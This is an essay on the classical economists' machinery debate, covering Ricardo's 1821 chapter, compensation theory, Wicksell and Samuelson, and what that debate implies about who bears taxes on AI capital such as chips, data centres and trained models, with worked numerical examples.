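# What the classical machinery debate predicts about taxing AI capital

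## The machinery question and the terms needed to follow it

The machinery question was a dispute over whether labour-saving machines harm the working class, and what the state should do about it. It arose in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, drew in writers on the Continent, and occupied economists from about 1815 to about 1870. A version of it has returned with artificial intelligence. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reviews five common proposals for taxing AI, including taxes on robots, on computing power and on the text that AI models generate. Judging such taxes requires knowing who ends up with the machines' earnings, and whether people would still build the machines if the state took a share. The classical economists studied both problems in relation to steam engines and power looms.

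### Who argued, and when

The dispute became urgent because of changes in the cotton industry. Handloom weavers, who worked at home or in small workshops, earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25 per cent less by 1820, according to MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Andrea Maneschi notes that Luddite machine-breaking and riots by workers who had lost their jobs became frequent, though people also marvelled at the machines. Manufacturers were not united in favour of machinery. Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills himself, had a plan to restrict its introduction. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, mentions this plan as a possible target of Ricardo's chapter on machinery. Berg (1980), in a history of the controversy, describes opinion as divided at every level of society. "The machinery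 question" then covered the effects of industry on the whole of human life, as Wilson points out in *J. A. Hobson and the machinery question*, though the economists dealt mostly with wages, employment and prices.

David Ricardo, a retired stockbroker and Member of Parliament, was the central figure in the economists' debate. John Barton, a Quaker writer on poverty, had argued in an 1817 pamphlet that machinery could hurt labourers. J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist and reviewer, became the fullest defender of the compensation theory, which Karl Marx later named and which claims that markets create as much employment as machinery destroys. McCulloch relied on the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who held that people pay for goods with other goods, so production creates the means to buy its output. Thomas Malthus and the Genevan J. C. L. de Sismondi replied that a whole economy can produce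 more than it can sell. Sismondi thought machinery made this worse because dismissed workers stop buying. Malthus, however, thought fixed capital was generally good for employment, and Ishii lists him with the Oxford economist Nassau Senior among the opponents of Ricardo's later view.

Two writers of the next generation took that later view seriously. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill rejected every attempt to prove that machinery cannot harm workers as a class, even temporarily, but he doubted that it often did. Marx studied Ricardo and Barton together in the manuscripts of 1861–63 published as *Theories of Surplus Value*. He went on to argue that capitalism maintains a permanent surplus of workers, and later Marxists saw the foundation of that theory in Ricardo.

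Ricardo reversed his view of machinery shortly after McCulloch had adopted the earlier one. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. When McCulloch wrote in January 1820 that the first effect of a new machine is to lower wages, Ricardo sent him a correction. McCulloch changed his mind, and in March 1821 he wrote in print that no improvement in machinery could reduce wages. Two months later Ricardo published the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In a new chapter, he announced a "considerable change" in his opinions and called the substitution of machinery for labour "often very injurious" to labourers. McCulloch protested bitterly, and Ricardo answered that the new conclusions were as demonstrable as geometry.

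MIT attributes Ricardo's change of mind to his witnessing the collapse of the weavers' living standards. The letters and notes in Piero Sraffa's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* suggest instead that argument changed his mind, through his notes of autumn 1820 on a book by Malthus, who had quoted Barton, and through an objection that a guest raised at his dinner table. The second account fits the chapter better, because Ricardo reasons there from assumptions and offers no evidence from the weaving districts.

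### Capital, produce, rent and tax

Ricardo defined capital as the part of a country's wealth used in production, including workers' food and clothing as well as tools and machinery. He divided it into fixed capital, which is durable, and circulating capital, which perishes quickly and needs frequent replacement. A brewer with valuable buildings and machinery uses a great deal of fixed capital, whereas a shoemaker, who spends chiefly on wages, uses mostly circulating capital. The distinction is one of degree, so a machine that wears out fast is close to being circulating capital. Mill drew the line more sharply, defining circulating capital as capital that serves its whole purpose in a single use, which puts a soap-maker's tallow in the same class as wages. Ricardo mainly meant wages when he wrote about circulating capital.

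The gross produce is a year's whole output, including what goes to workers. The net produce is what remains for profit and land rent after replacing wages and used-up capital. In one of Mill's examples, a farmer spends 2,000 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) to maintain labourers for a year, and they raise 2,400. The gross produce is 2,400 quarters and the net produce is 400. Owners and workers have different stakes in the two figures. Ricardo observed that a man who makes £2,000 a year on a capital of £20,000 has no reason to care whether it employs a hundred people or a thousand.

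That £2,000 is a return of 10 per cent, which Ricardo usually takes as the general rate of profit in his examples. The nearest modern idea is the normal return, the return an investor must expect before investing. If savers can earn 5 per cent elsewhere at the same risk, nobody will put £100 into a machine they expect to earn less than £5 a year after upkeep and wear.

Economic rent is income above what is needed to get an investment made or a resource supplied. Ricardo's main example was land. Suppose that equal amounts of labour and capital yield 100 quarters of corn on the best land and 90 on the next best. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population has to farm the second grade as well, a farmer will pay up to 10 quarters to use the best land, and the landlord collects this rent without having improved the soil. If farming spreads to a third grade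 that yields 80, the rent of the best land rises to 20. Ricardo added that machines would earn rent in the same way if each year's new ones were worse than the old. Since new machines are normally better, he treated their earnings as profit.

Tax incidence refers to who ends up poorer because of a tax, which may not be the person who hands over the money. In an example of Ricardo's, a manufacturer who sells £10,000 of goods a year owes £200 in tax and raises the price of the goods to £10,200 to keep the usual rate of profit, so the customers bear the tax. According to Ishii, McCulloch argued that a tax on wages falls on workers when labour is plentiful, but that employers have to raise wages to cover it when labour is scarce.

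### What AI capital consists of

AI capital is the chips, data centres, robots and trained models that perform tasks in place of workers or alongside them. Ricardo separated goods that labour can multiply almost without limit from goods that it cannot, such as rare statues or wines from one particular soil. AI capital includes both kinds, and this mixture is its most important feature for tax purposes.

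Chips, robots and data centre buildings are goods that people can reproduce at a cost. A shortage may raise their price well above that cost for a time, but the high price gives producers a reason to build more. Sites and power connections are harder to add. Where the local grid has no spare capacity, a plot that already has a large connection is like Ricardo's best land. A data centre's yearly lease therefore combines two kinds of income, much as a farm's did. Ricardo pointed out that the "rent" of a drained and fenced farm is partly a payment for the soil and partly a return on the drains and fences.

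Leading models are the difficult case. Copying a trained model costs very little, but its owner can keep it secret, and a rival must spend heavily to train one as good. The owner's earnings above the normal return look like rent, but some of them may be the prize that induced investors to pay for the training, and that part is not rent. Ricardo described the same pattern in machinery, where whoever first usefully applies a machine makes "great profits for a time", until competition brings the price down to the cost of production. How long that takes with AI models is an open question. Korinek and Lockwood count unreplicable datasets and monopoly profits from market concentration among the likely sources of rent in an AI economy, but they concede that rents are hard to tell from normal returns in practice.

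### One firm, with the terms applied

Suppose, with invented figures, that a claims office pays its clerks £10 million a year, has no other costs, and sells its services for £11 million. The normal return is 10 per cent, so its £1 million profit is just enough to keep the owners in the business. The office then dismisses half the clerks, which saves £5 million, and pays £4 million a year for AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps) running on chips that it rents from a cloud company.

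The office uses up each month's computing within the month, as the soap-maker uses up tallow, so it has not bought any fixed capital. The cloud company owns the durable equipment. The classical argument about machines still applies, because Mill wrote that money moved from wages to materials is as much withdrawn from labourers as money fixed in machinery. He added that such a shift seldom if ever happens, because improvements economise on materials, but with rented AI it is the ordinary case.

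Some of the £4 million still reaches workers. Ricardo imagined a machine that costs £5,000, lasts one year and replaces a hundred men. Eighty-five men build it, and the rest of the price is the builder's profit. Suppose likewise that £2 million of the office's payment, traced back through every supplier, goes to people who make chips, build data centres and run power stations. Another £1 million is the normal return on the capital involved, and the last £1 million is rent on a well-connected site and a leading model.

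| £ million a year | Before AI | Just after the switch | Once rivals have switched too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, at the office and its suppliers | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Profit of the office | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Normal return of the AI suppliers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rent on site and model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Price customers pay | 11 | 11 | 9.9 |

Just after the switch, net produce has risen from £1 million to £4 million and wages have fallen by £3 million, while the office handles the same number of claims. The office keeps the extra profit only until its competitors make the same switch. Then the price falls to £9.9 million, which covers the office's outlay of £9 million plus a 10 per cent return, and the gain goes to customers. The £1 million of rent remains, because competition among claims offices does not create another site or another model. McCulloch and Ricardo disagreed about whether workers like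 the dismissed clerks would find new jobs paid for by the customers' savings.

If the state taxed the rental of chips and collected the tax from the cloud company, who bore the tax would depend on what the rental contained. If competition had already pushed the rental down to cost plus the normal return, the company would not keep replacing its chips unless the rental rose, so the tax would pass to the office and then to its customers. A company whose model nobody can match might instead be charging the most the office will pay, just under the £5 million that the clerks cost. It could not raise the charge without losing the business, so the tax would come out of its rent.

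### Two premises a modern reader may not share

The classical economists generally assumed that employers advance wages out of capital, a stock that exists before the work produces anything. In Ricardo's machine example, the employer begins each year with a store of food and necessaries for his workers. If the store shrinks, so does employment, however much people want to buy. Mill's rule was that demand for commodities is not demand for labour. According to Taussig's *Wages and Capital*, Mill's account dominated economic thought for nearly a generation before it came under attack. A modern employer, by contrast, pays wages from sales or a bank loan, and expected sales affect hiring. On the classical premise, the £3 million that left the wage bill is lost to wages until somebody saves an equal sum. Without that premise, new employers can hire the clerks sooner, provided they see a market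 for what the clerks would make.

The other premise is that population responds to wages. Ricardo defined the natural price of labour as the wage that lets workers subsist and keep up their numbers. When pay rises above it, families grow and the added workers bring pay back down. When pay falls below it, privation reduces the number of workers. This natural wage covers comforts that custom has made necessary as well as bare subsistence, and Ricardo allowed that steady growth of capital might keep actual wages above it indefinitely. Even so, the premise makes wages look like a cost of production with little left over to tax. Ricardo concluded that as long as wages are moderate, taxes can come only from profit and rent. Birth rates in rich countries no longer follow pay in this way, and wages there do leave room for tax. Korinek and Lockwood put labour's share of United States federal revenue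 at about three quarters.

### What it means for a classical theory to predict

None of these writers foresaw AI, and the machinery chapters of Ricardo and Mill contain no proposal to tax machines. The debate's predictions about a tax on AI capital are therefore inferences that follow if the classical premises hold. Ricardo also argued conditionally. He said he wished to prove only that machinery "may be attended with a diminution of gross produce", and that labourers suffer whenever this happens. The conditions are demanding. Meacci (2008), in *The Machinery Question*, notes that Ricardo's capitalist operates in a closed economy and has to build the new machine himself, without any extra saving. Mill called his comparable example "purely ideal" but still thought the reasoning sound.

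A prediction of this sort can fail because the reasoning contains a mistake, as McCulloch believed Ricardo's did, or because the premises do not describe the economy in question. In the second case, the failure is little evidence against the reasoning. Adding a premise can also reverse the practical advice. Ricardo argued that machinery may put people out of work, but he also said that no state could safely discourage it, because capital that was denied its best return domestically would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

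## Ricardo's argument that machinery can harm workers

Until about 1820, Ricardo thought that labour-saving machinery benefited everybody, apart from the trouble of moving capital and workers between trades. Competition would lower the price of whatever the machines made, so landlords and capitalists would gain as consumers. Workers would gain too, as long as their money wages held up, which he expected. If better machines let the stocking trade make four times as many stockings with the same labour, but demand only doubles, some stocking-makers lose their jobs. The capital that paid them still exists, and its owners want a return on it. Ricardo reasoned that the owners would hire as many workers as before to make something else, since people's desire for clothes, furniture and other comforts has no obvious limit.

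In his 1821 chapter, Ricardo kept this view for landlords and capitalists but withdrew it for workers. He traced his mistake to the assumption that gross income rises whenever net income does. He had assumed that if a machine was profitable, the country's total output must have grown, so employers could still pay everyone. But an owner will build a machine that maintains or increases the net produce even if it reduces the gross produce, on which workers depend.

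### The example, year by year

Ricardo imagined a capitalist who both farms and makes necessaries. He has £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is in buildings and implements. The other £13,000 is a store of food and necessaries, which he pays to his workers as wages over the year. In an ordinary year they produce £15,000 of food and necessaries. He consumes £2,000 of this, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital, and begins the next year with £13,000 again. Then, for one year, he sets half his men to building a machine. The figures below are Ricardo's except for the last row, which assumes a wage of £25 a year.

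| £ | Ordinary year | Machine under construction | First year with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,500 |
| Circulating capital at the start, paid as wages | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Machine produced | 0 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Profit, which the owner consumes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | 13,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
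| Men employed | 520 | 520 | 220 |

In Ricardo's example, nobody loses work while the machine is being built. A year later, the owner has only £5,500 of food left to pay wages, enough to employ 220 men, so 300 lose their jobs. That is more than the 260 who built the machine. The owner is no poorer, because the machine makes up the difference in his capital, but he cannot use it to pay wages. He also consumed his usual £2,000 of food that year, although only half the usual amount was produced. If he had consumed £1,000 instead, he could have kept 260 men.

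From then on, the smaller workforce and the machine produce £7,500 a year, which covers £5,500 in wages and leaves the same £2,000 profit. Gross produce has halved, but the owner is no worse off, and his £2,000 may buy more if machinery has made goods cheaper. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurts them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

### The premises behind the figures

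The men lose their jobs because the store is too small to pay them, so the example depends on the classical premise that wages come out of existing capital. The American economist Paul Samuelson had defended Ricardo's conclusion with a different argument, but he thought this premise was a plain mistake. In *La Falacia Clásica Clásica*, the Spanish translation of his article, Samuelson (1994) accused Adam Smith, Ricardo, Barton, Mill and Marx of making it. He argued that wages are one of many things an employer pays for in advance, and that a dollar advanced to a worker is no different in kind from a dollar spent renting a durable machine. In his view, the total wage bill results from what happens in markets and cannot be the cause of the wage.

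Amendola and Gaffard (2009), in *Revisiting the ‘machinery effect’*, replied that Samuelson had misread the classical idea of the fund that pays wages. They argued that the classical economists meant capital that its owners have not yet committed to any form. They cited the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons, who preferred to say that capital is fixed in a railway rather than that a railway is fixed capital. Once an owner has fixed his capital in a machine, he needs time to recover it as food or money.

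This reply holds for the period just after the machine is built, which is the period Ricardo described. If half the workforce of a closed economy spends a year building machines, there will be less to eat the next year, and bank loans cannot change that. A single modern firm does not face this limit, because its workers can buy food that other people have grown. The premise applies again only if machine-building draws labour away from consumer goods across the whole economy.

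The example also requires that building the machine reduce the supply of goods that workers live on. Suppose the owner had saved £7,500 from his profits over several years and used it to hire extra men to build the machine. He would still have the original £13,000 when they finished. He might no longer want all 520 men for the old work, but he could afford to employ them at something. The example therefore holds only if the owner builds the machine without extra saving, which is a serious restriction.

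The least controversial premise is that employers care only about net produce. Marx, who attacked much of the chapter, called it "perfectly correct". But it leaves unclear why the owner builds the machine if he makes £2,000 both before and afterwards.

Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, answered this by looking for assumptions under which Ricardo's exact figures hold. In their version, farmers grow corn on three grades of land. The worst grade pays no rent and fixes the rate of profit at 10 per cent, and the new machine works only on the middle grade. A farmer who compares costs at the existing rents sees that the machine would bring extra profit, so he builds it. Competition for the middle land then drives up the rent until the landlord has all the extra corn and profit is back at 10 per cent. The landlord did nothing to earn this gain, and the fact that it goes to him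 bears on how much of it a tax on machines could collect.

Their reconstruction also assumes that the economy neither grows nor shrinks, that the original buildings and tools never wear out, and that every process uses fixed capital and labour in the ratio of 7 to 13, which keeps relative prices constant. Introducing the machine must not change which land is the worst in use or how farmers work it. Ricardo stated hardly any of these conditions, and Freni and Salvadori do not insist that he had them in mind. They add that such strong assumptions isolate the effect and do not make it rare. That is fair, but because the example depends on them, it can show only that the harm is possible.

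Ricardo claimed that the result would be the same if the machine made cloth. With fewer workers to pay, the clothier needs less food from the farmers. The farmers grew that food to get cloth, so they have to move some of their capital into making cloth themselves. Freni and Salvadori find no difficulty with this if only landlords buy the cloth, because the cost of a luxury does not affect the rate of profit. If workers wear the cloth, a cheaper way of making it raises profits at any given wage, so Ricardo's constant 10 per cent rate of profit is possible only if the new method costs exactly as much as the old. In that case they can reproduce his result. A clothier and a farmer with £20,000 each pay £26,000 in wages between them before the machine and £18,500 after it, the same loss of £7,500 as in the first example. A method slightly better than the old one would raise profits and cause some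 growth, which might or might not replace the lost jobs.

### Horses, and harm without a fall in output

Ricardo also described a case in which workers suffer even though gross produce rises. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he could use the food of fifty of them to feed horses instead, and that the horses would bring him a larger crop.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each unit is one man's food for a year, and the price of the horses is ignored. Before the change, the farm yields 110 units, of which the 100 men eat 100 and the farmer keeps 10. Afterwards it yields 115, of which the remaining 50 men eat 50, the horses eat 50 and the farmer keeps 15. Gross and net produce both rise, but 50 men are out of work. To keep all 100 men, the horses and his original income, the farmer would need a crop of 160 units.

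In his notes on Malthus, Ricardo had already asked whether using horses for nearly all of men's work would help the working classes, even if it increased the produce. In the published chapter, he wrote that the displaced men could not go back to farming, but that if the land yielded more, they might find work in manufactures or as servants. Marx asked in the margin of this passage why the men could not farm if farmers cultivated more land.

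Marx also thought Ricardo made too much of falling output. He argued that output did fall in agriculture when horses replaced men or sheep replaced corn, but that it was absurd to extend this to industry, which could sell its goods abroad. He reworked the main example so that the machine and the smaller workforce make as much food as the full workforce did. If a tenth of the machine wears out each year, the food is now worth £8,250, made up of £5,500 in wages, £2,000 in profit and £750 for wear. There is enough food to feed the dismissed men, but it goes to people who can pay for it. The owner could rehire a few of the dismissed men only if cheaper food allowed him to cut the wages of those he had kept.

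Ricardo's example of horses fits AI better than his example of a machine, because a data centre consumes electricity every year as horses consume oats. If the data centre's customers pay for it with money they used to spend on wages, the workers it replaces can be worse off even while total output grows.

### What Ricardo took from Barton

Ricardo's argument rests on a distinction Barton had already drawn, between capital that employs people and capital that does not. In a pamphlet of 1817, Barton wrote that the demand for labour depends on the growth of circulating capital, not fixed capital. He reckoned that a piece of British muslin took at least a hundred times as much fixed capital as a similar piece of Indian muslin, and at most a hundredth as much circulating capital. A country might therefore grow richer without employing more people. Barton even imagined an industrious nation putting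 all its annual savings into fixed capital, which would add nothing to the demand for labour once it was built.

Piero Sraffa's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* found that Barton's pamphlet seemed to make no impression on Ricardo when it came out. Four years later Ricardo praised it in the machinery chapter, which Marx took as his acknowledgement that Barton had set him thinking. In a footnote, however, Ricardo objected that an increase of capital could hardly fail to increase the demand for labour somewhat, though less than proportionately. Barton had said that new fixed capital might fail to create jobs. Ricardo went further and said that it could destroy existing ones, which Marx considered the chapter's real advance.

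Barton also argued that employers gain by hiring more people when wages fall and prices hold, but try to do everything by machinery when wages rise faster than prices. Ricardo agreed that "machinery and labour are in constant competition" and attributed high wages to expensive food. He thought this explained why there was less temptation to use machinery in America than in England. Marx replied that the Americans used more machinery than the English, even though their food was cheap, because workers were scarce there. His reply challenges Ricardo's explanation based on food prices, but not the claim that machinery competes with labour.

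### Whether lower wages would bring the workers back

If cheap labour encourages hiring, workers who have lost their jobs should be able to find work again by accepting less pay. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell developed this idea into the best-known objection to Ricardo. He agreed that a machine could lower wages but denied that it could lower a country's output under free competition, because as long as idle workers could produce something of value, somebody could make a profit by hiring them.

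In a simple example, ten farms each employ ten men at £10 a year and raise a crop worth £150, leaving each owner £50. A new machine enables two men to raise a crop worth £80 on the same farm, after the machine's costs, leaving the owner £60. At a wage of £10, every owner adopts the machine and eighty men lose their jobs. Wicksell argued that these men would offer to work for less. When the wage has fallen to £8.75, the old method leaves an owner £62.50, the same as the machine does. At any lower wage, owners prefer the old method, and all hundred men can work again.

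| Ten farms together | Men at work | Output | Wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | £1,500 | £1,000 | £500 |
| Wage free to fall, same population | 100 | £1,500 | £875 | £625 |
| Wage returns to £10 as population falls | 20 | £800 | £200 | £600 |

In the second row the machine stands unused, yet its existence has moved £125 from workers to owners. If farms could vary the number of workers more freely, some owners would keep the machine while others hired more workers, and output would rise above £1,500. Workers would still be worse off without a scheme for sharing the gain. According to Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, Wicksell held that innovation benefits everybody if it comes with schemes for sharing the profits.

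The third row gives Samuelson's defence of Ricardo. If £10 is the natural wage, at which workers can just keep up their numbers, then a wage of £8.75 means that their numbers decline. As they do, one farm after another goes over to the machine, and the wage gets back to £10 only when twenty men are left. Everyone who remains has work. Net produce has risen from £500 to £600, and gross produce has fallen from £1,500 to £800, as Ricardo said could happen. Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, proved the point formally and used an example with robots to show where Wicksell had gone wrong. Wicksell had believed that output could not fall in an efficient economy, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. It can fall if the number of workers falls too. Samuelson returned to the subject a year later in an article entitled *Ricardo Was Right!*

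The defence succeeds on Ricardo's own terms, but it depends entirely on low pay reducing the population. In a country where it does not, the second row is nearer the truth, and the harm is lower wages with no fall in output. However, a minimum wage, a benefit that people can live on or custom can also hold wages up. If one of these keeps pay at £10, the owners will choose the machine, as they do in Samuelson's case. Output then falls to £800, and eighty men are unemployed. A modern economy can therefore produce Ricardo's result without his theory of population, but only if the machine yields less per farm than the men did.

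Some economists also doubt that lower wages lead employers back to methods that use more labour. *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment* bases this objection on the "capital critique", a set of arguments, mostly from the 1960s, that the cost of a production method does not change in any simple way with wages and profits. Freni and Salvadori mention a worked case in which a higher wage leads firms to choose the less capital-intensive of two techniques, the reverse of what Barton and Ricardo expected. Such cases show that Wicksell's mechanism can fail, but not how often it does. The same doubt applies to Ricardo's claim that expensive labour leads employers to adopt machines.

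### Gradual invention and later saving

Ricardo had imagined a sudden discovery and its immediate use to make the principle clear. In reality, he wrote, inventions come gradually. They mostly affect where people invest new savings, and they draw little capital away from its existing uses. The demand for labour then keeps growing as capital grows, but more slowly than capital does.

This qualification greatly weakens the example for a growing economy. Freni and Salvadori conclude that growth would absorb the displaced workers, leaving a temporary slowdown and some unemployment between jobs. The qualification matters less in their stationary economy. If farmers there introduce the new machines gradually, employment probably ends up higher than after a sudden change but still below where it began.

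Ricardo also expected the savings from machinery to fund new jobs eventually. Cheaper goods allow an owner to live as well as before on less money and save the difference. Ricardo argued that these yearly savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the gross revenue originally lost. In his example, the wage fund is £7,500 short. If the owner can now maintain his standard of living on £1,500 a year and save £500, the gap closes in fifteen years, or in about ten if he also saves a 10 per cent return on the capital he has added. Both figures assume that all the new capital goes into wages, whereas Ricardo thought that a growing share would go into machinery.

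Freni and Salvadori's reconstruction offers some support for Ricardo's optimism about the longer run. After the machine is introduced, farmers in their model cultivate 4,200 units of the worst land in use, down from 8,450. If the economy then started to grow, it could grow for longer before farmers had to turn to poorer land, which eventually lowers profits in Ricardo's system.

Workers might find employment sooner if the owners spent their income on things that employ more labour. A landlord who uses £10,000 to buy furniture and carriages employs the people who make them. If he spends it on food and clothing for servants, he employs the people who produce those things and the servants as well. Ricardo applied the same reasoning to a wartime tax. £500 spent by the state on soldiers and sailors supports more people than the £500 of furniture, clothes and books the taxpayer would have bought.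 But the sums needed can be very large. In Freni and Salvadori's version, landlords who spend their rents on goods made entirely by hand would need at least £8,250 of additional rent to make up for the lost jobs, compared with a total rent of £1,100 before the machine.

Readers of the chapter disagree about whether the harm is lasting. Humphrey describes Ricardo as arguing that machinery hurts labour permanently. Amendola and Gaffard see a temporary shortage of funds during the changeover, which ends when the more productive machines have rebuilt the stock that pays wages. They rely on a model by the British economist John Hicks, in which every production process has a construction phase that incurs costs and produces nothing, followed by a phase of use. An economy converting to a new method must rely on the output of its older equipment during the construction phase. Ricardo's text supports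 both readings, since his numerical example contains no recovery but the paragraphs after it describe one. On either reading, the harm lasts as long as new saving does not make up the shortage in the funds that pay wages.

### The exact condition for harm

Ricardo's own condition, a fall in gross produce, is too narrow, as his horses show. A better one comes from asking what is left to pay workers at the end of a year. Measure everything in the goods that workers live on, and let *G* be the gross produce, *U* the part that goes to maintain machines, animals and materials, *N* the net produce, and *H* the part of the net produce that its owners put back into hiring, either by saving it and paying it out as wages or by employing servants. The amount available for labour in the next year is

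*W* = *G* − *U* − *N* + *H*.

A machine harms workers as a class if it reduces *W*. This happens when gross produce rises by less than the combined rise in upkeep and net produce, minus any increase in hiring by the owners. In Ricardo's main example, *G* falls by £7,500, nothing else changes, and *W* falls by the same amount. On the farm, *G* rises by 5, but upkeep rises by 50 and net produce by 5, so *W* falls by 50. Similarly, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* argues that automation today can raise wages only if it comes with new tasks that make labour more productive, or with enough extra hiring in sectors that complement it.

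If wages cannot fall, a lower *W* leads employers to hire fewer people. If wages can fall, as Wicksell supposed, everyone may stay in work but earn less. Either outcome can occur without a fall in the country's output, so growth in national income is not evidence that workers have escaped harm.

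## Whether displaced workers find other work

A machine that shrinks the fund for wages in its first year may enlarge it later. Meanwhile, the workers it displaces may find jobs in other trades, and according to the compensation theory, they will. In *Capital*, Marx attributed a strict version of this theory to James Mill, his son John Stuart Mill, McCulloch, Robert Torrens and Senior. In this version, machinery that displaces workmen "simultaneously and necessarily" frees enough capital to employ the same men again. John Stuart Mill does not belong on the list, because he thought all such proofs fallacious. Senior allowed two exceptions.

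The economists who did expect compensation thought it would happen through several mechanisms. Cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things. Building the machines takes labour. Owners reinvest their higher profits, new products create new trades, and unemployed workers become worth hiring when they accept lower pay. Each mechanism can work or fail independently of the others.

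### What customers do with the money they save

McCulloch, Say and Senior relied mainly on the effect of cheaper goods. A lower price can raise sales so much that the trade using the new machine needs more workers than before. In *A Treatise on Political Economy*, Say reckoned that one printer did the work of 200 copyists, yet the book trade came to employ perhaps a hundred times as many people as before. McCulloch expected the same of cotton. He wrote that if an improvement let a tenth of the workers make the old quantity at a tenth of the price, demand would grow greatly. It would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone in the trade, which is plausible for cotton in 1820 but not for every good. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, Senior described a device he had seen in Birmingham that let one man cut as many corkscrews as sixty had before. Demand for corkscrews would not grow sixtyfold,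 so the trade would need fewer cutters.

When a machine does the same work with fewer people, the theory that displaced workers find other jobs depends on what customers buy with the money they save. Jean-Baptiste Say gave an example in *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*. Twenty men near Paris grind grain by hand and together earn 12,000 francs a year. Equipment and the owner's profit bring the total cost of grinding to 16,000 francs. A windmill run by one man does the same work for 6,000. Nineteen men lose their jobs, but customers have 10,000 francs more to spend on other things, which those men can help to make.

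Say's figures fall slightly short of full compensation. Each man earned 600 francs, so the 10,000 francs would pay only sixteen of the nineteen at the old rate, even if all of it became wages. If a third of the price of the other goods goes to profit and rent, the money would pay only eleven. Total wages can fall even when total spending doesn't, if customers switch to goods with less labour in them.

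Mill objected on different grounds. He wrote that customers' extra money "will not create the other things" unless somebody has the capital to produce them, and that the dismissed workers have stopped buying, which cancels the customers' additional demand. Say answered that the nineteen earn an income as soon as they start producing again, and that this income buys what they add to the market. Both arguments are sound but limited. Say showed that there is enough demand for what the nineteen produce once they are back at work, but not why anyone would hire them in the first place. Until somebody does, shops' total sales do not rise.

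### Markets that stop growing

Sismondi thought the customers' savings would be far too small to employ the displaced workers. In *Political Economy*, he imagined 100,000 women knitting ten million pairs of stockings a year by hand, which sell at 5 shillings a pair. After the cost of materials, £2 million is left, or £20 for each woman. Then 1,000 workers with stocking frames make the same number, but the price falls by only 10 per cent. Customers could save £250,000, enough to support 12,500 people. In practice, Sismondi argued, they go on paying 5 shillings and get slightly finer stockings, which gives work to another hundred stocking-makers. A further hundred people build and repair the frames, so 1,200 people have work where 100,000 had it before.

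Say found the weak point in Sismondi's arithmetic. If the price hardly falls while almost the whole wage bill disappears, somebody must be receiving the difference. In the version Say attacked, Sismondi counted 30 million francs a year as interest on fixed capital and profit. At 15 per cent, that implies a capital of 200 million francs, but 1,000 frames at 600 francs each cost only 600,000. Say calculated that the stockings would cost about 12 million francs to make by machine, compared with 50 million by hand, leaving customers 38 million to spend on other things.

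Say was right about the cost, but his conclusion holds only if competition brings the price down to that cost. The owner of a machine that nobody else could copy might charge nearly the old price and keep the 38 million. Whether the knitters found other work would then depend on how the owner spent that money. Sismondi believed that one rich manufacturer buying luxuries encouraged industry far less than a hundred households living in modest comfort.

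Sismondi accepted machinery in a growing market. He thought the stocking frame had been a benefit because it let the poor afford stockings, and that the trouble would start when everyone already had them. In a passage that Lenin later quoted, he specified a nation with no foreign trade and unchanging consumption. Those conditions may hold for one product, but machinery would threaten employment in general only if they held for nearly all products at once.

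Malthus imagined that machinery could produce everything Britain made for itself with a third of the labour. People could then buy three times as much, but he doubted that they would want to. He thought a peasant who would work longer hours for tea or tobacco "might prefer indolence to a new coat", and a merchant who stayed in business to afford claret would not do so for plainer goods. He was even more certain of the danger if people saved the money instead of spending it. McCulloch saw no danger in saving because he expected savings to become new capital. He also thought human desires were unlimited, except for food and a few other things.

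Yet Malthus saw "little reason to apprehend any permanent evil" from machinery as things stood. In the year to January 1818, Britain exported more than £29 million of cottons, woollens and hardware in exchange for goods that people would work to buy, such as tea, sugar and wine. Unlike McCulloch, he thought compensation depended on such markets and did not follow automatically from cheaper production. His peasant is also a poor example of harm, since a man who chooses leisure because he has enough is better off, unlike a knitter who cannot find work.

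Malthus made the more practical objection that some capital is lost when it moves between trades. In his example, manufacturers who each spent £20,000 on labour now need only £10,000 to supply a limited market. Each has £10,000 to invest elsewhere, but some of his old equipment has become useless, so less than his full capital reaches the new trade. According to Ishii, McCulloch replied that circulating capital creates the employment and can move without loss. But workers who change trades lose much of the value of their skills, even if money moves without loss. Marx pointed out that workers who had spent years on one narrow operation were worth little outside their old trade, and that each year's young recruits competed for the vacancies. Employment in a trade can therefore recover without the dismissed workers ever returning to it.

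### Building the machines and reinvesting the profits

Say observed that when a city replaces its water-carriers with pipes, it needs carpenters, masons and smiths to lay the pipes. Marx tested this argument with a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 men at £30 a year each, dismisses fifty of them and spends their £1,500 on a machine. As with Ricardo's £5,000 machine, part of the price is profit, so building the machine takes fewer men than it replaces. The manufacturer will not need another until it wears out, so the machine-builders would stay employed only if one manufacturer after another dismissed workers to buy machines.

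Marx's comparison holds over the whole life of the machine but not in every year. Building a durable machine can take more labour in one year than the machine saves in a year, so a construction boom may hide job losses for a while. In Ricardo's example, too, nobody was out of work until the machine was finished. Marx added in his manuscripts that the argument that machine-building makes up for lost jobs belonged to a time when people still made machines largely by hand.

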